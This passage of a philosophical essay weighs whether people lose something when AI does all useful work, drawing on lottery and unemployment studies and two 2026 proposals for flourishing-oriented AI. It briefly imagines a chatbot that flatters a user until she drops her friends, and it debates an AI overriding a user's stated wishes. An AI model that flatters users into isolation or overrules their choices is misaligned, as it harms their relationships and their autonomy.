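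Critics object that difficulty we choose is a poor substitute for real need. Suppose the grower once stayed up through a frosty night, lighting fires between the rows to save the blossom. She was cold and tired, but a town's fruit depended on her. If she lights the same fires now, when a machine could warm the whole orchard, she is like someone who hides her own keys for the satisfaction of finding them.

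Near the end of Suits's book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which the people of utopia decide that life isn't worth living if it is only a game. They start persuading themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-built ones, and that their scientific problems are still unsolved. Suits evidently suspected that many people need to believe they are doing something useful, even if they have to deceive themselves.

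Defenders of games can reply that although the golfer chose her obstacle, the difficulty is real, since she can't sink a long putt by pretending to. Thomas Hurka, whose perfectionism values carrying out difficult plans, thinks success at a hard task has some value even if the goal is trivial, but more if the task is equally hard and the goal is good. On his view, the grower keeps only part of what made her frosty night valuable.

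Another reply is that it is odd to hope that others will need us. The grower was useful that night because people would otherwise have had no fruit. A doctor who regretted a new vaccine because it left her with fewer sick children to treat would have her priorities wrong. This is a good reason to welcome automation, but it doesn't show that nobody loses by it, since the vaccine may still leave a devoted doctor unsure what to do with herself.

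A better reply is that needs can be real even when people choose them. People who have a baby choose to create someone who needs them, but the baby's hunger is still real. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopia no longer applies, which is Alexander's favorite idea in the book. No machine would rescue a climber who fell into a crevasse there. The danger alone wouldn't make her useful, because nobody needs her to reach the top. But two climbers roped together would need each other, even though both had chosen to be there.

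Such places raise hard questions about consent. Alexander asks what should happen if the climber, as she lies dying, shouts that she regrets her choice. If machines would save her, she never really needed her partner, and if they wouldn't, people would die when help was easily available. People may still be able to depend on each other in less dangerous ways, as a choir that agrees to sing without machines depends on its tenors.

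Alexander also doubts that sport would stay interesting. Success in weightlifting depends largely on biology and training. If a computer could work out from someone's genes and training plan exactly how much she would lift in two years, the competition would come down to who missed the fewest sessions. That might spoil weightlifting for spectators, but it wouldn't necessarily spoil it for people who like getting stronger. Most people who play sport today already know they won't win a championship.

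### People with money and people without work

Studies of lottery winners provide some evidence about how people live when they don't need to earn. Sweden's lotteries award large sums more or less at random among people with the same number of tickets, so researchers can compare winners with similar players who won less. In 2017 David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist and colleagues reported that winners' annual earnings fell by about 1.1 per cent of the prize. Someone who won 200,000 dollars would therefore earn about 2,200 dollars less a year, which suggests that most winners kept working.

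In a study published in 2020, Lindqvist, Robert Östling and Cesarini surveyed more than 3,000 lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by about 0.04 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 51st or 52nd. The gain showed no sign of fading, which counts against the idea that people get used to everything. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. Unearned money doesn't seem to ruin people's lives, but these winners could keep jobs in which others relied on them.

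People who lose their jobs do much worse. In 2009, Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined the results of more than 200 studies and found that 34 per cent of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16 per cent of people in work. Unemployment itself seems to cause part of the difference, as with the German workers described earlier.

More free time doesn't necessarily make people's lives better. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. Loans from the village library fell by about half in two years, although the villagers had more time to read and the library had stopped charging. Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a timetable, company outside the family, a part in a common purpose, status and regular activity. But Marienthal was also very poor, so we can't tell from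 this case how much of the villagers' apathy came from lack of work and how much from lack of money.

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, a 2022 paper by Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues, reports an experiment that separated the effects of work from those of income. The researchers randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh into three groups. For two months, one group did simple paid work, another received the same amount of money without working, and the third received only a small fee for answering surveys. Paid work improved psychological well-being substantially more than the cash alone did. When the researchers offered the workers another week's work without pay, 66 per cent accepted, although they were poor.

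This is strong evidence that work can benefit people apart from its pay, but weaker evidence that they benefit from being useful, because the job also got them out of their shelters and gave them something to do. Danaher could argue that a well-organised chess league might do the same. To find out whether being useful matters in itself, researchers would need to compare a useful job with an equally absorbing and sociable pastime that paid the same.

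In a 2010 German study, Andreas Knabe and colleagues asked people to reconstruct the previous day hour by hour. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives and enjoyed similar activities less than people with jobs did. But they spent more of the day on things they enjoyed, so on average they felt about as good. If that is right, a hedonist should be much less worried about unemployment than someone who judges well-being by life satisfaction. In 2014 Clemens Hetschko, Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that unemployed people in Germany became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they still had no job. Much of their earlier dissatisfaction may have come from not doing what people their age were expected to do.

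That matters a lot for a society in which nobody is needed, because nobody there would be failing. People's neighbours wouldn't have jobs either, so they would have less reason to make the painful comparisons that Rayo and Becker's model predicts. Life there would therefore probably be less bad than studies of unemployment suggest.

Lottery winners might give us too optimistic a picture, because they can choose between leisure and a useful job, and most keep working. The refugees had lost their homes and had few other ways to fill the day, so almost any occupation might have helped them, and two months is too short to show how they would have adapted to living on cash. All these people also lived in societies that still needed someone's work. No study can show how people would feel if no one's work were needed, or how their children would feel after growing up without expecting to be needed.

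A society in which AI does the useful work is still a long way off in late 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, find no general loss of work, but they report that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19 per cent below that of their peers. Some young people may therefore already be finding it harder to start doing useful work. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). Even in programming, where AI is strongest, it raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September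 2026).

### Two proposals for AI that supports flourishing

AI's designers have to decide how it should treat its users long before it does all the useful work. Under two proposals from 2026, designers would aim to promote flourishing as well as prevent harm.

In *Positive Alignment*, Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, compare current safety research to a psychology that studies only mental illness. An AI can follow every rule and still flatter its users or do their thinking for them. The researchers want AI to act more like a good doctor, who promotes health as well as treating disease but leaves the final decision to the patient. One measure of success would be whether users who get help with a task also learn to do it on their own.

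In *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, define flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good, including her surroundings. They suggest judging AI products by their effects on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. They argue that we can't "outsource" reasoning, creativity, relationships, meaning or joy without giving up our flourishing. For example, drawing a picture is different from ordering one from a machine, even if the machine's picture is better.

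The proposals differ most clearly over human nature. Laukkonen and colleagues say that well-being can't be treated as "fixed or universal", because culture, age and technology change what people value. They mention perfectionism as one of four families of theory and decline to choose between them. They expect some values, such as safety and close relationships, to recur in many cultures, but they don't derive these from a human essence, so their proposal could change if human nature did.

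VanderWeele and Teubner rely much more on what makes us human. They describe reasoning as part of flourishing, partly because it distinguishes us from other creatures, and they expect much of human nature and flourishing to be "relatively universal", with some variation between cultures. Their appeal to what distinguishes us comes close to step 3 of the peach argument and has the same weakness, since a capacity can be distinctively human without being good for us. Their advice doesn't depend on that premise, though, because someone who wants to keep thinking for herself already has a reason not to let a chatbot do it for her.

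The idea of outsourcing also covers only part of the grower's problem. She can refuse to let a machine paint her pictures or choose her friends, but she can't stop everyone else from buying fruit grown by machines. VanderWeele and Teubner recognise that AI can make software engineers and teachers redundant, and ask developers to think in advance about other careers for them. Such planning would help people in the early stages of shallow redundancy, when other useful careers still exist.

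Suppose the grower has sold her orchard and spends her evenings with a chatbot that agrees with everything she says. She enjoys it more than seeing her friends and has stopped ringing them. A system designed only to satisfy her preferences would keep talking to her in the same way.

Laukkonen and colleagues propose that a chatbot's response to a user should depend on what she has asked for. If she once told it that she wanted to stay close to her friends, it should sometimes resist her wish for another hour of flattery and remind her of that goal. She could also choose a system that simply follows instructions. They call this kind of help "consented guidance" and contrast it with experts imposing goals on her. But they leave open what an AI should do if its own judgement of her long-term good conflicts with what she says she wants.

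VanderWeele and Teubner would intervene whether or not she had stated a goal. They want AI products to ask users at set intervals whether they would be better off doing something else, and to point them back towards other people. They would go further with companionship products like her chatbot and stop companies from developing most or all of them, because they expect these products to harm relationships in the long run. That fear is plausible for a flattering chatbot, but it is a strong conclusion about the whole category when trials of AI companions have so far found mostly small or uncertain effects.

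For cases like hers, Teubner's later paper with Ruan and colleagues adds the rule that a gain in one part of a person's life must not hide a serious loss in another. By that rule, her evenings, however pleasant, couldn't make up for losing her friends. A hedonist would reject the rule, because hedonists think enough pleasure can make up for any loss.

The case is harder if the grower thinks it over and says she no longer wants friends. Laukkonen and colleagues would have the AI respect her own goals, which suggests that it should accept this. But a year of flattery may have helped form that goal. Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* identifies the same circularity in systems that learn people's values from behaviour that earlier systems have already shaped. The essay borrows John Stuart Mill's comparison of a person to a tree and concludes that a person has to direct her own growth.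 An AI can help by showing her options she has stopped noticing.

A sensible designer could therefore treat the user's new goal as doubtful until she has spent time away from the chatbot. If she spends a month seeing her friends and still prefers the chatbot, it is hard to justify overruling her. VanderWeele and Teubner would answer that real relationships are part of human flourishing whatever she prefers. Someone who doubts step 3 could still tell her that people often regret losing their friends, and that friends are much harder to get back than a chatbot.
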